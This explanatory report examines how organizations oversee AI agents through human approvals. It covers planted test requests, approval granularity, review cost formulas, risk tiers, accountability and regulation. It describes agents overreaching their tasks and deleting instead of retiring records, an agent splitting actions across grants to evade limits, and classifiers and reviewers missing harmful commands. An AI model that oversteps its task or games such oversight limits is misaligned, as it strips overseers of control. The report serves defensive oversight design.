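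A company could do the same with approval requests. Every so often the system would send Sam a fake request, such as a deletion list that includes suppliers with orders last week, and block the deletion whatever Sam answered. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers worked this way but planted only one command per person, enough to measure how the group performed but not any individual. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. Developers have already begun testing the monitors with planted failures. Testing monitors and reviewers together would also reveal harmful actions that never reach a person because the monitor didn't flag them.

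A single reviewer's catch rate takes time to measure. If Sam caught 10 of 20 planted requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and 20 tests at one a week would take nearly five months. Pooling the team's results would give a useful figure sooner, but it wouldn't show whether Sam was better or worse than the others.

Planted approval requests also have to be convincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where screeners found 88% of planted threats on average. When 51 of its screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about a third to be unrealistic in some way. Examples include a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide one, and an object that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. If screeners learn to recognize such images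 as fakes, their scores will overstate how well they find real weapons. Planted approval requests would have the same weakness if, for example, they always arrived at the same time of day or named suppliers that don't exist.

Planted tests may also improve attention. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary trials. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms, when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials, all or half of which contained a known target. In a later experiment people searched for both Ts and Os, and the benefit was greater for whichever letter appeared more often in the planted trials. Eye tracking suggested that people had become better at noticing features of the planted letter rather than searching more of the display.

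Approving an agent's actions is very different from finding letters, and no published study appears to show that planted requests make people better reviewers. But if the same pattern held, testing Sam only with suppliers who had unpaid invoices would make Sam better at spotting unpaid invoices and help little with seasonal suppliers. The company should therefore vary the harm in its planted requests and base some of them on mistakes its own agents have made.

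If an organization plants fake requests to test its approvers, the approval record has to mark each one as a test, in a field that the approver can't see. Otherwise an investigator might later find that an approver authorized a disastrous deletion and spend days looking for damage that never happened.

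## How finely to ask for approval and what it costs

The approval screens that helped people refuse more harmful requests also took them about twice as long. Few companies could spare the time to show such a screen for every command an agent runs, so they have to decide the grain of an approval, meaning how much activity it covers. At the finest grain, Sam approves each tool call. Sam could instead approve the agent's whole plan, grant it limited powers for an afternoon, or write a standing rule that applies until somebody changes it.

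### Four grains of approval

| Grain | What the trail can later prove | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Each call | Sam approved this exact command | Harm spread over several harmless-looking calls, and anything Sam approves unread |
| Whole plan | Sam approved these steps before the work began | Details the agent settles later, and departures from the plan |
| Grant with a time limit and a budget | Sam set the limits, and the action fell within them | Any mistake small enough to fit the limits |
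| Standing rule | A named person allowed this class of action, perhaps years ago | Harmful actions in situations the rule's author didn't foresee |

Approving each call gives the best evidence about a particular action, because software can bind the approval to the exact command. But some calls do much more than others. If the agent deletes all 412 suppliers with one command, Sam gets one request. If it deletes them one at a time, Sam gets 412, which would take almost four hours at 33 seconds each. Since the agent writes the commands, it also determines how finely Sam reviews the work, even though nobody intended that.

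Sam sees a plan before the agent has changed anything, so Sam could notice that the plan has "delete" where Dana said "retire" while the mistake is still easy to fix. But if the agent writes the plan before it searches the purchase history, the plan can't list the suppliers. The trail would then prove that Sam agreed to "delete suppliers with no recent orders", but not to delete any particular supplier. The trail would also have to link each later command to the step that covers it, and software can't easily tell whether a command stays within a step written in ordinary English.

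A grant gives the agent a limited power for a limited time. One for the supplier task might look like this:

```
GRANT 77     approved by sam, October 16, 14:10
agent        agent-purch-02, working for dana
may          mark suppliers inactive
only if      no orders in 6 months and no unpaid invoices
budget       50 suppliers
expires      October 16, 17:00
```

Software counts down the budget and blocks the 51st supplier. Before approving, Sam can work out the worst case: all 50 choices are wrong. But a budget limits only what it counts. A $5,000 spending limit would not stop the agent from deleting records, since that costs nothing. The agent could also use all 50 choices on seasonal suppliers without breaking any condition. There seem to be no experiments on how well people choose such limits.

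A standing rule saves the most effort but provides the least information about any one action. Some systems try to derive rules from people's past decisions. Yan describes one called Janus, which turns a person's answer to a single request into a broader rule. In a test with simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always fit a later one.

### Why rejected plans are not caught harms

Plan approval looks promising because Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more often. They may well do so, but arithmetic alone could produce the gap. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, and users object to each step 3% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that they object to at least one step is

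1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%.

Under these assumptions, users would reject 39% of plans even if they examined each step no more closely than a permission request. Real plans vary in length and objections aren't independent, so this probably isn't the whole explanation, but it does show that the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

People also reject safe plans because they want a different one. To find out whether reviewing plans catches more harm than reviewing individual requests, researchers would have to plant the same dangerous step in some of each. Anthropic planted dangerous commands only in individual requests in its experiment with 1,053 testers. Some harmful actions can't appear in a plan, such as those prompted by instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file the agent opens later.

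### A test of rules that users write themselves

In August 2026, Yan tested standing rules on 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

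Some participants approved or refused every action. Others answered only the requests that a model passed on to them. The rest first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
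| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They answered far fewer requests but didn't reliably save time, because writing the rules took time too. The adjusted estimate was 13 seconds saved, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the time savings to grow over longer use, since people write the rules only once.

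The rules had so little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left them to decide later. Every action that involved private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked all of it without blocking anything the tasks required. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" there. The others had some reason to be cautious, since they couldn't know what would come up that day, and "never" rules in other categories blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

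People who had written rules were also more permissive when the agent asked for approval. They approved 66.8% of the overreach requests they saw, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action. For the request to delete the old timesheet, the figures were 59% and 35%. Anyone who had chosen "never" for deletions didn't see that request, so those who did see it may have been more permissive to begin with. But that can't explain the gap in the table, which also counts automatic blocks. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's data can't confirm this.

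The result has weaknesses. After the initial random assignment, Yan recruited more people for the rules group alone. The gap was larger in the original random sample, at 25 points, but only 16 people in that sample were in the rules group. The participants also had no money or data at stake. The study measured how far people let an agent go beyond its task, which isn't necessarily harmful, and people with the authority to widen a task are allowed to do so. In the group asked to approve everything, for example, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would probably welcome.

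Even a decisive rule works only if software recognizes the actions the rule covers. In a separate test, Yan had a model sort 120 tools into categories using their descriptions. A "never" rule based on the model's labels missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

Yan suggests showing people examples of the requests an "ask" rule will produce, and offering narrower rules based on their repeated approvals, such as always allowing messages to one colleague. For reversible actions, the software could show a short countdown and go ahead unless the person cancels. The trail would then need a new kind of entry, which should leave the approver field empty and note that nobody canceled, because someone who doesn't cancel in time hasn't approved the action and may not have been at the desk.

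### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to ask at all depends on what a review costs and what it prevents. On average, a review pays for itself when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × w.

- p is the share of requests that are harmful.
- d is the catch rate.
- L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- c is the cost of one review.
- f is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses.
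- w is the cost of one wrong refusal.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer's time costs $90 an hour, and a review takes 33 seconds, or about 83 cents. This was the median time for the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers caught 76% of harmful requests with it. Leaving wrong refusals aside for a moment, the break-even loss is

L = c ÷ (p × d) = $0.83 ÷ (0.001 × 0.76) ≈ $1,100.

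If reviewers caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, the break-even loss would be about $6,100.

Wrong refusals can cost more than the reviews themselves. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 14.2% of harmless requests. If each of those refusals wasted five minutes of somebody's time, worth $7.50, they would add about $1.06 to the average cost of a request. That would raise the break-even loss for the better reviewers from $1,100 to about $2,500.

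These inputs are rough. The 76% catch rate is probably too high for requests that are so rarely harmful, and Anthropic's testers may have spent much less than 33 seconds on each request. At five seconds each, a review would cost about 12 cents, and the break-even loss would be only about $900 even at the testers' low catch rate.

A quick, careless review can therefore pass the test and still be a poor safeguard. If the possible loss is $1 million, each request carries an expected loss of $1,000. A reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6% prevents $136 of that for less than a dollar, but the company still bears the other $864. The company should also consider how much a better screen, a backup or a smaller grant would prevent. The formula uses averages, so a company should be more cautious than it suggests about any loss that could put the company out of business.

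The loss also depends on how easily the data can be recovered. If Sam can restore the 412 suppliers from last night's backup in an hour or two, a mistaken deletion costs perhaps $200, and by this formula a review isn't worthwhile. If there is no backup and staff must spend 15 minutes collecting each supplier's details again, the work takes 103 hours and costs about $9,300. A review is then worthwhile at either catch rate, before counting wrong refusals.

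The share of harmful requests matters just as much. One in 1,000 might be reasonable for routine commands, but an agent is much more likely to misinterpret a vague instruction such as "retire suppliers we no longer use". If one in 20 such deletions were a mistake, the break-even loss would fall to $22 for the better reviewers and $122 for the worse ones. A company could therefore justify asking for approval on vague requests even when a mistake would cost little.

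How much harm a reviewer prevents also depends on which checks the request has already passed. In Anthropic's experiment, the auto mode classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers caught only six of those 116. If a company already uses such a classifier and its reviewers catch the same share of what it misses, spending 33 seconds reviewing every request would pay off only for losses above roughly $146,000. If they caught 76%, the threshold would be about $9,900. A company considering human review as a backstop should therefore find out how many of the harmful requests its classifier allows are caught by its reviewers.

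### What trivial requests cost the important ones

The formula treats each review separately, but a long run of requests can lower the catch rate for the next one, as seemed to happen in Anthropic's experiment.

Suppose Sam gets one important request a day, with a 1% chance of being harmful and a possible loss of $20,000. If Sam sees it early and catches harmful requests 17% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did at that stage, the review prevents an average of $34 in losses. If 50 trivial requests come first and Sam's catch rate drops to 5%, as the testers' did, the review prevents only $10. The trivial requests have then cost the company $24, or 48 cents each, in addition to Sam's time. The true figure could be smaller, because some of the decline in the experiment may have come from differences between testers, but a company that counts only the time spent clicking "approve" will still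 underestimate the cost of trivial requests.

Removing trivial requests also makes it easier to justify having a person review the rest. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack, according to Vorwerck. Suppose a company sorted 1,000 requests this way and the one harmful request was among the 100 that reached a person. The share of harmful requests among those the person reviewed would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the break-even losses would fall to about $110 and $610. Sam might also catch a larger share of the harmful requests, since people seem to miss fewer targets when the targets are less rare.

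This works only if the model sorts the requests correctly. If it had put the harmful request among the routine 900, nobody would have reviewed it, and Sam's improved attention would have made no difference.

### Delays and output

Long before AI agents, software teams disagreed about whether formal approval made changes safer. DORA, a research program on how organizations build and deliver software, examined the question in a survey reported in *State of DevOps 2019* (2019). Teams were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organization required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval reduced the share of changes that caused failures. Extra approvals slowed releases, so teams released larger batches less often, and DORA linked these larger batches to a higher risk of failure.

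The survey can't show that approvals caused the poor performance. DORA observes that organizations often add approvals after something goes wrong, so weak teams may have more of them. DORA's performance ranking is also based partly on speed, so any slow process counts against a team. The finding about failures is harder to dismiss, because these boards exist to prevent failures.

Slow approvals could easily lead agents to send larger batches. If Sam answers requests within minutes, Dana's agent can propose 20 suppliers at a time, and Sam can read every name. But if Sam takes a week, Dana will sensibly tell the agent to put everything into one request, and Sam will get a list of 412 suppliers.

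DORA still recommends approval, but by a colleague on the same team who reviews each change, with the system recording who wrote the change and logging an authenticated approval. This satisfies separation of duties without an outside board. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* explains that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. Sam knows the supplier database well, which is a reason to ask Sam rather than a committee. Teams that clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be among the best performers, which suggests that some of the harm to performance comes from not knowing whom to ask.

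InfoQ (2026) reports that DORA's newer work on the financial return from AI still recommends small batches, along with automated testing and frequent integration of code changes.

For agents, the available figures come from a company with a product to promote. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. This is a correlation, and the people who adopted auto mode may already have been the heaviest users. A pull request is also only a proposed change, not a finished improvement. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This measures the effect of auto mode more directly, but it doesn't measure how much of the extra work was useful.

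Waiting for approval can take longer than the review itself. An engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. If it had needed permission at 10:15, it would have sat idle all night waiting for a decision that takes half a minute. A grant with a budget avoids this because the person makes the decision before leaving.

### When to check work in progress

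If Dana's agent takes 16 steps to prepare its list, she could check after every step, only at the end, or somewhere in between. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates which schedule should take the least time.

In an initial observation of eight people using agents, most people checked the result first and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. An early mistake meant redoing a lot of work because all the later steps depended on it.

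Suppose the user last confirmed the work after step i, and the next check comes after step j. If every step takes about the same time, the expected time to finish the task correctly is

T(i, j) = C + P × T*(j) + Σ Qₘ × [D × (m − i) + F + R × (j − m + 1) + T*(m − 1)],

where the sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j.

- C is the time to check the result at step j.
- P is the chance that every step since i is correct, in which case the user moves on.
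- Qₘ is the chance that the first error is at step m.
- D is the time to inspect one step while looking for the error.
- F is the time to explain the correction.
- R is the time the agent needs to redo one step.
- T*(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step k, or zero if k is the last step.

A program finds the fastest schedule of checks by working backward from the end of the task and comparing every possible next check at each step. The schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. For a 16-step image-editing task, the model's schedule checks nearly every step if the agent gets each one right 70% of the time or less, but checks only once, at the end, if the agent gets each one right 99% of the time.

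Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents on shopping, image-editing and video game tasks. People took an average of 229 seconds per task with the model's schedule, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people had to think about only the latest steps. Thirty-nine of the participants preferred checking along the way.

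Most of the saving came from early errors, where the schedule cut total time by about 29%. For late errors, it added 4.5%. Every task in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would have had none, and the extra checks would only have slowed those runs down. The average saving in practice would be smaller, and smaller still with today's more reliable agents.

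Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, but agents often got those tasks wrong. The participants' preferences would therefore have been a poor guide to where checks were needed.

The model fits the preparation of Dana's list well, but it doesn't fit the deletion, because it measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo any work it gets wrong. As the agent became more reliable, the model would eventually move the only check to the end of the task, after the agent had deleted the suppliers. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

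### Tiers for the supplier task

DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because people then can't concentrate on the changes that need attention. Some companies already sort their agents' actions by risk. At Nuro, for example, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and its contents, and let the classifier decide about others.

For the supplier task, a company could sort actions by whether it can undo them, whom they affect, and how much a mistake would cost. In this invented version, Kim runs accounts payable and Lee administers the company's systems.

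| Tier and action | Reversibility, reach and value | Approval | Person recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search purchase records and draft a list | Changes nothing, and a mistake wastes minutes | Standing rule | Sam, as author of the rule |
| 2. Mark up to 50 suppliers inactive | Easy to undo, affects purchasing staff, and could cost hundreds of dollars | Grant for one afternoon | Sam, as the person who set the limits |
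| 3. Mark more than 50 suppliers inactive | Easy to undo, but could delay orders across the company and cost thousands | Plan with the full list attached | Sam, as approver of that list |
| 4a. Cancel a standing payment | Hard to undo fully, affects another company, and the cost varies widely | Each payment | Kim, as approver of that payment |
| 4b. Permanently delete suppliers | Impossible to undo without a backup, and could cost $9,300 or more | Each command, with two approvers | Sam and the head of purchasing |
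| 5. Delete the log of these actions | Impossible to undo, and could ruin any later investigation | Never | Lee, as author of the rule |

Every record lists Dana as the requester. If an action fits two tiers, or the software can't determine which one it belongs to, the higher tier applies.

The agent begins by drafting the list under Sam's standing rule. Nobody approves the search itself, and the record shows no approval for it. The list has 412 names, so the agent can't use a tier 2 grant. Instead, it asks Sam to approve a plan to mark them all inactive. Unlike a plan written at the start, this one can include the exact list, because the agent has already done the research. Kim gets a separate request for each of the three payments. That makes four approvals in all, and neither Sam nor Kim has to review the other's area.

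For payments, the company should consider what a mistake would cost, not the amount of the payment. One of Dana's three payments is for insurance. The premium might be only $300 a month, but if the agent cancels the payment and the warehouse burns down, the company could lose millions. A rule that let the agent cancel any payment under $500 would let it cancel this one without asking Kim.

The software also has to add up related actions, and the count should cover the whole task, including any part the agent hands to another agent. Otherwise the agent could stay in tier 2 by marking 50 suppliers inactive under each of several grants, and it might do so just because smaller requests succeed more often. DORA describes a similar automatic check for software, which blocks any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. Sam's database could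 block the deletion of more than 100 suppliers a day, no matter who had signed.

Tiers also give people a reason to choose the safer action. Marking suppliers inactive needs only Sam's approval, while deleting them needs two people's, so Dana and her agent will usually prefer the reversible action. If the company wants the records gone, it can mark them inactive first and delete them later. The wait has to be long enough for mistakes to show. If the agent marked the suppliers inactive in October and deleted them after 90 days, the seasonal ones would be gone by mid-January, two months before anyone tried to pay them. With a one-year wait, someone in purchasing would find them inactive in March, and Sam could restore them.

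## Who the named person should be and what they answer for

A name on an approval record suggests that this person could have stopped the action, which is true only if they had the authority to refuse it and the knowledge and time to judge it. Few people meet all three conditions for any one action.

### Five candidates for one deletion

Suppose Dana's agent again proposes to delete the 412 suppliers. Lee wrote the company's rule on bulk deletions. Noor, who heads the purchasing systems team, is the agent's accountable owner. The approver is whoever receives the software's request, which this time is an on-call engineer.

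| Candidate | Authority to refuse | Knowledge to judge | Time to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, the requester | Can cancel her task, but has no say over Sam's records | Knows what she meant by "retire", but not which suppliers are seasonal | Probably, since she is waiting for the result |
| On-call engineer, the approver | Yes | Very little | Depends on what else has gone wrong that night |
| Sam, who owns the database | Yes, if the software asks | Yes, if the screen shows how the agent chose | Needs over an hour for the full list |
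| Noor, the agent's accountable owner | Can switch the agent off, but doesn't see single requests | Knows the agent's purpose and limits, but not the suppliers | None for this deletion, but had weeks before deployment |
| Lee, author of the rule | Could have banned bulk deletions in advance | Knew the type of action, but not this case | As long as needed, but only when writing the rule |

Sam is the best choice of approver because the company can supply what Sam lacks by putting the dates on the screen and setting aside an hour, or by having the agent send shorter lists. Teaching the on-call engineer which suppliers get paid in spring would be hard.

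Noor and Lee couldn't have judged this deletion, but they made earlier decisions that mattered at least as much. Noor let the agent delete records when its job only required marking them inactive. Lee decided that one person's approval was enough for any number of suppliers.

### What each of them answers for

The trail should therefore list several people, each next to the decision they made. If the company loses its seasonal suppliers, the person with the most to explain depends on what happened:

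- If Dana knew that purchasing wanted to keep the records and asked for their deletion anyway, she answers for the request.
- If Sam had an hour, saw the dates and approved the list, Sam answers for the approval.
- If the screen left out the dates, its designer answers for that.
- If the rule sent Sam far more requests than anyone could read, Lee answers for the rule.
- If the agent never needed the power to delete, Noor answers for granting it.

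Several of these could be true at once, and a record with five names can make it easy for each person to blame the other four. One person should have to explain the whole incident and make sure the company fixes the cause. Noor is the natural choice because she can change or stop the agent, but this role doesn't put her at fault for Sam misreading a list.

### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the person closest to it, even if they had little control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the operator's expense.

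One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down over a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks.

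The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is closer to the problem with approvals. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the plane. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard the autopilot hadn't failed, so only the crew could have. A company makes the same mistake if it considers its approval software to be working whenever the software displays a request and waits for a click, because Sam is then the only part of the process that can fail.

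People in a moral crumple zone are sometimes at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking for when its software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, may have been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Elish argues that the people who disabled the automatic braking and relied on a bored human as the backup also had control over what happened.

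Operators escaped blame for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Elish suggests this was because investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story reached the public, and because the operators had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. An authorization trail could help an innocent approver in the same way if it preserved what the approver's screen showed, but a trail with only the approver's name would make unfair blame more likely.

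Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. She also writes about public blame, which isn't the same as legal liability.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and policy documents on human oversight of algorithms, including those that advise judges on whether to release a defendant. It finds that most research contradicts the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People follow bad advice from algorithms and often override good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably fix this.

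His second objection is that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt and shift accountability from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

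Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the decision suits an algorithm and show evidence that its staff can oversee this one. The public would then review both, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. A private company could adopt most of this and leave out the public review. Before the agent went live, Noor would have to show, using planted test requests, that people in Sam's position catch bad deletion lists often enough to justify asking them.

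The low catch rates for ordinary permission prompts support Green's first objection. But much of his evidence comes from people second-guessing predictions that an algorithm makes better than they do. Sam, by contrast, knows something about the suppliers that the agent doesn't. Approval is more likely to work when the approver has such information, which is another reason to choose approvers for their knowledge instead of rank or availability.

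Green doesn't want algorithms to run without people, and removing names from the trail wouldn't solve the problem he raises. If the record named nobody, Sam would be safe from unfair blame, but Lee and Noor would escape blame too.

### Recording the conditions of the review

A better response is to name the people who designed the process and to record the conditions under which the approver worked. The approval record could include an invented section like this:

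```
decision       approved by sam after 9 seconds
question       "Is any supplier on this list still needed?"
workload       61 requests answered since 9:00, 14 waiting
screen         version 12, approved by noor, no dates shown
if refused     no manager's permission needed
rule           bulk-delete-needs-data-owner, version 3, by lee
agent          purchasing agent, deployed by noor
```

The lines after the first show that Sam was working through a queue that nobody could have read properly, on a screen that omitted the one useful fact. Lee and Noor would need to explain the queue and the screen. An investigator who read only the first line might conclude that Sam was careless.

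The line about refusals matters because people can find it hard to use the authority they formally have. Green mentions agencies that require a written reason and a supervisor's approval before staff may override an algorithm, and suggests that researchers evaluate the practice. But if only refusals need a reason, approving becomes easier than refusing. A company that wants reasons for high-risk actions should ask for them for both approvals and refusals.

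Noor and Lee may be reluctant to collect evidence against themselves, so someone outside their teams should decide what the record contains and check a sample of it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers much of this for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and education. That category would probably include an agent that rejects job applicants but not one that tidies up supplier records.

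**Article 12** requires high-risk systems to log events automatically over their lifetime. The logs generally don't have to name a person, except for remote biometric identification, which recognizes people from a distance, usually by their faces. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

**Article 14** requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and be aware of the risk of relying on it too much. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. National or EU law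 can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if two checks are considered disproportionate.

The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system. The word "separately" is important here because if the operator shares the answer first, the log will contain two names but perhaps only one real check, as with the nurses' shared checks.

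Article 26 requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These organizations must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

The Act addresses authority and knowledge directly, but it doesn't mention time. A regulator could argue that an overseer with 14 requests waiting lacks the "necessary support", though the argument's success would depend on how courts read the phrase.

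It is also unclear how to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that Sam has a "refuse" button and attended a training course, but it would take an experiment to find out whether Sam notices a bad list.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems in areas such as employment and credit, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for those systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI covered by product safety laws, such as medical devices.

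### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version dates from May, with an update in June.

The framework divides responsibility among four groups. Senior leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data, product teams build and test the agent, security teams set the baseline protections, and users follow the policies and report problems. In one of the framework's case studies, the accounting firm PwC Singapore makes a "use case owner" responsible for whether an agent suits its purpose and has proper human oversight, which is roughly Noor's job. Other staff, whose role is similar to Sam's, review each draft the agent writes.

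Under the framework, each agent should have a unique identity tied to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". Only the human user is a person, so a company could follow this advice and still have a trail that ends at "Purchasing" or at another piece of software. In both cases, it should add a named person.

IMDA recommends that a human approve irreversible actions before they happen, and that software refuse an action by default if it can't reach an approver. It also says companies should audit the approvers. They should track how quickly approvers respond and how often they reject or change what an agent proposes, since a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. They should also look for "outlier" humans whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

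These figures help show where to look, but like approval rates, they don't prove how well anyone reviews. An approver whose figures stand out might be the only person reading the lists. Green found guidance that treats a decision as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, and he warned that more overrides don't mean better decisions. An approver who knows that managers count refusals could refuse a few harmless requests a day to look diligent.

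In one of the framework's case studies, the named person is the one who sets the agent's limits. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, an agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that specifies which records the agent may use and the most it may pay in total. The director doesn't approve each salary, and the trail doesn't record any such approval.

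### Britain's Senior Managers regime

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can penalize the manager personally, but it must first show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job.

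In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose move to a new computer system in 2018 left many customers unable to use their accounts. The regulator found that he hadn't done enough to make sure a key supplier was ready, although the supplier had given assurances. A bank manager who relied on a vendor's claim about how many harmful actions its permission classifier blocks might face similar questions.

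The regime deals with Elish's problem better than a list of approvers does, because a manager stays responsible even when a junior employee clicks approve. Managers answer for taking reasonable steps, so they aren't blamed for every failure. But the regime doesn't identify who approved a particular payment, so a bank also needs the detailed trail. It applies only to financial firms. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying it, partly by requiring a regulator's advance approval for fewer roles.

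### Sponsors for agents in Microsoft Entra

Some identity software already requires a company to assign someone to each agent. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which creates and manages identities for agents, has three easily confused roles. A "sponsor" is responsible for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether the company still needs it, so this role is the closest match to an accountable owner. An "owner" is a technical administrator and can be software. A "manager" is the person the agent reports to in the company's hierarchy.

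Only the sponsor is compulsory. Nobody can create an agent identity without one, and a person who creates it through an application without choosing a sponsor usually becomes the sponsor. Dana could therefore end up answering for an agent because she set it up.

A sponsor can also be a group. Each agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has the sponsor's rights. This helps when someone is on vacation, but it can mean that no single person knows they are responsible for the agent. Group membership also changes, so an investigator would need to know who belonged to the group on the day of the deletion.

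Sponsors can disable an agent in an emergency, but they don't approve its individual actions. Entra Diff (2026), a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reported in September that sponsors can't turn a disabled agent back on. An owner or administrator has to do that. This division is sensible because Noor can stop a misbehaving agent at once without the technical rights to reconfigure it.

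The system is weakest when a sponsor leaves. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that, unless a company sets up automated workflows, the agents pass to the sponsor's manager without notice. The record then contains a current, valid name, but that person may not know the agent exists. Microsoft offers workflow tasks that email the manager and any other sponsors. This helps, but as with a departed author's standing rules, it is safer to suspend the agent until a successor accepts it.

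### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's recent outages show how much who or what is named as responsible can depend on who tells the story. In December 2025, an outage hit a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times linked it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called it user error, saying that Kiro asks for authorization before acting by default but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

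Amazon said in February 2026 that the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have led to the same problem with any tool. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle who was responsible. Somebody gave the employee those permissions, and somebody designed a process that let one person use them on a live system without a second check. Amazon seems to have recognized this, since it responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems.

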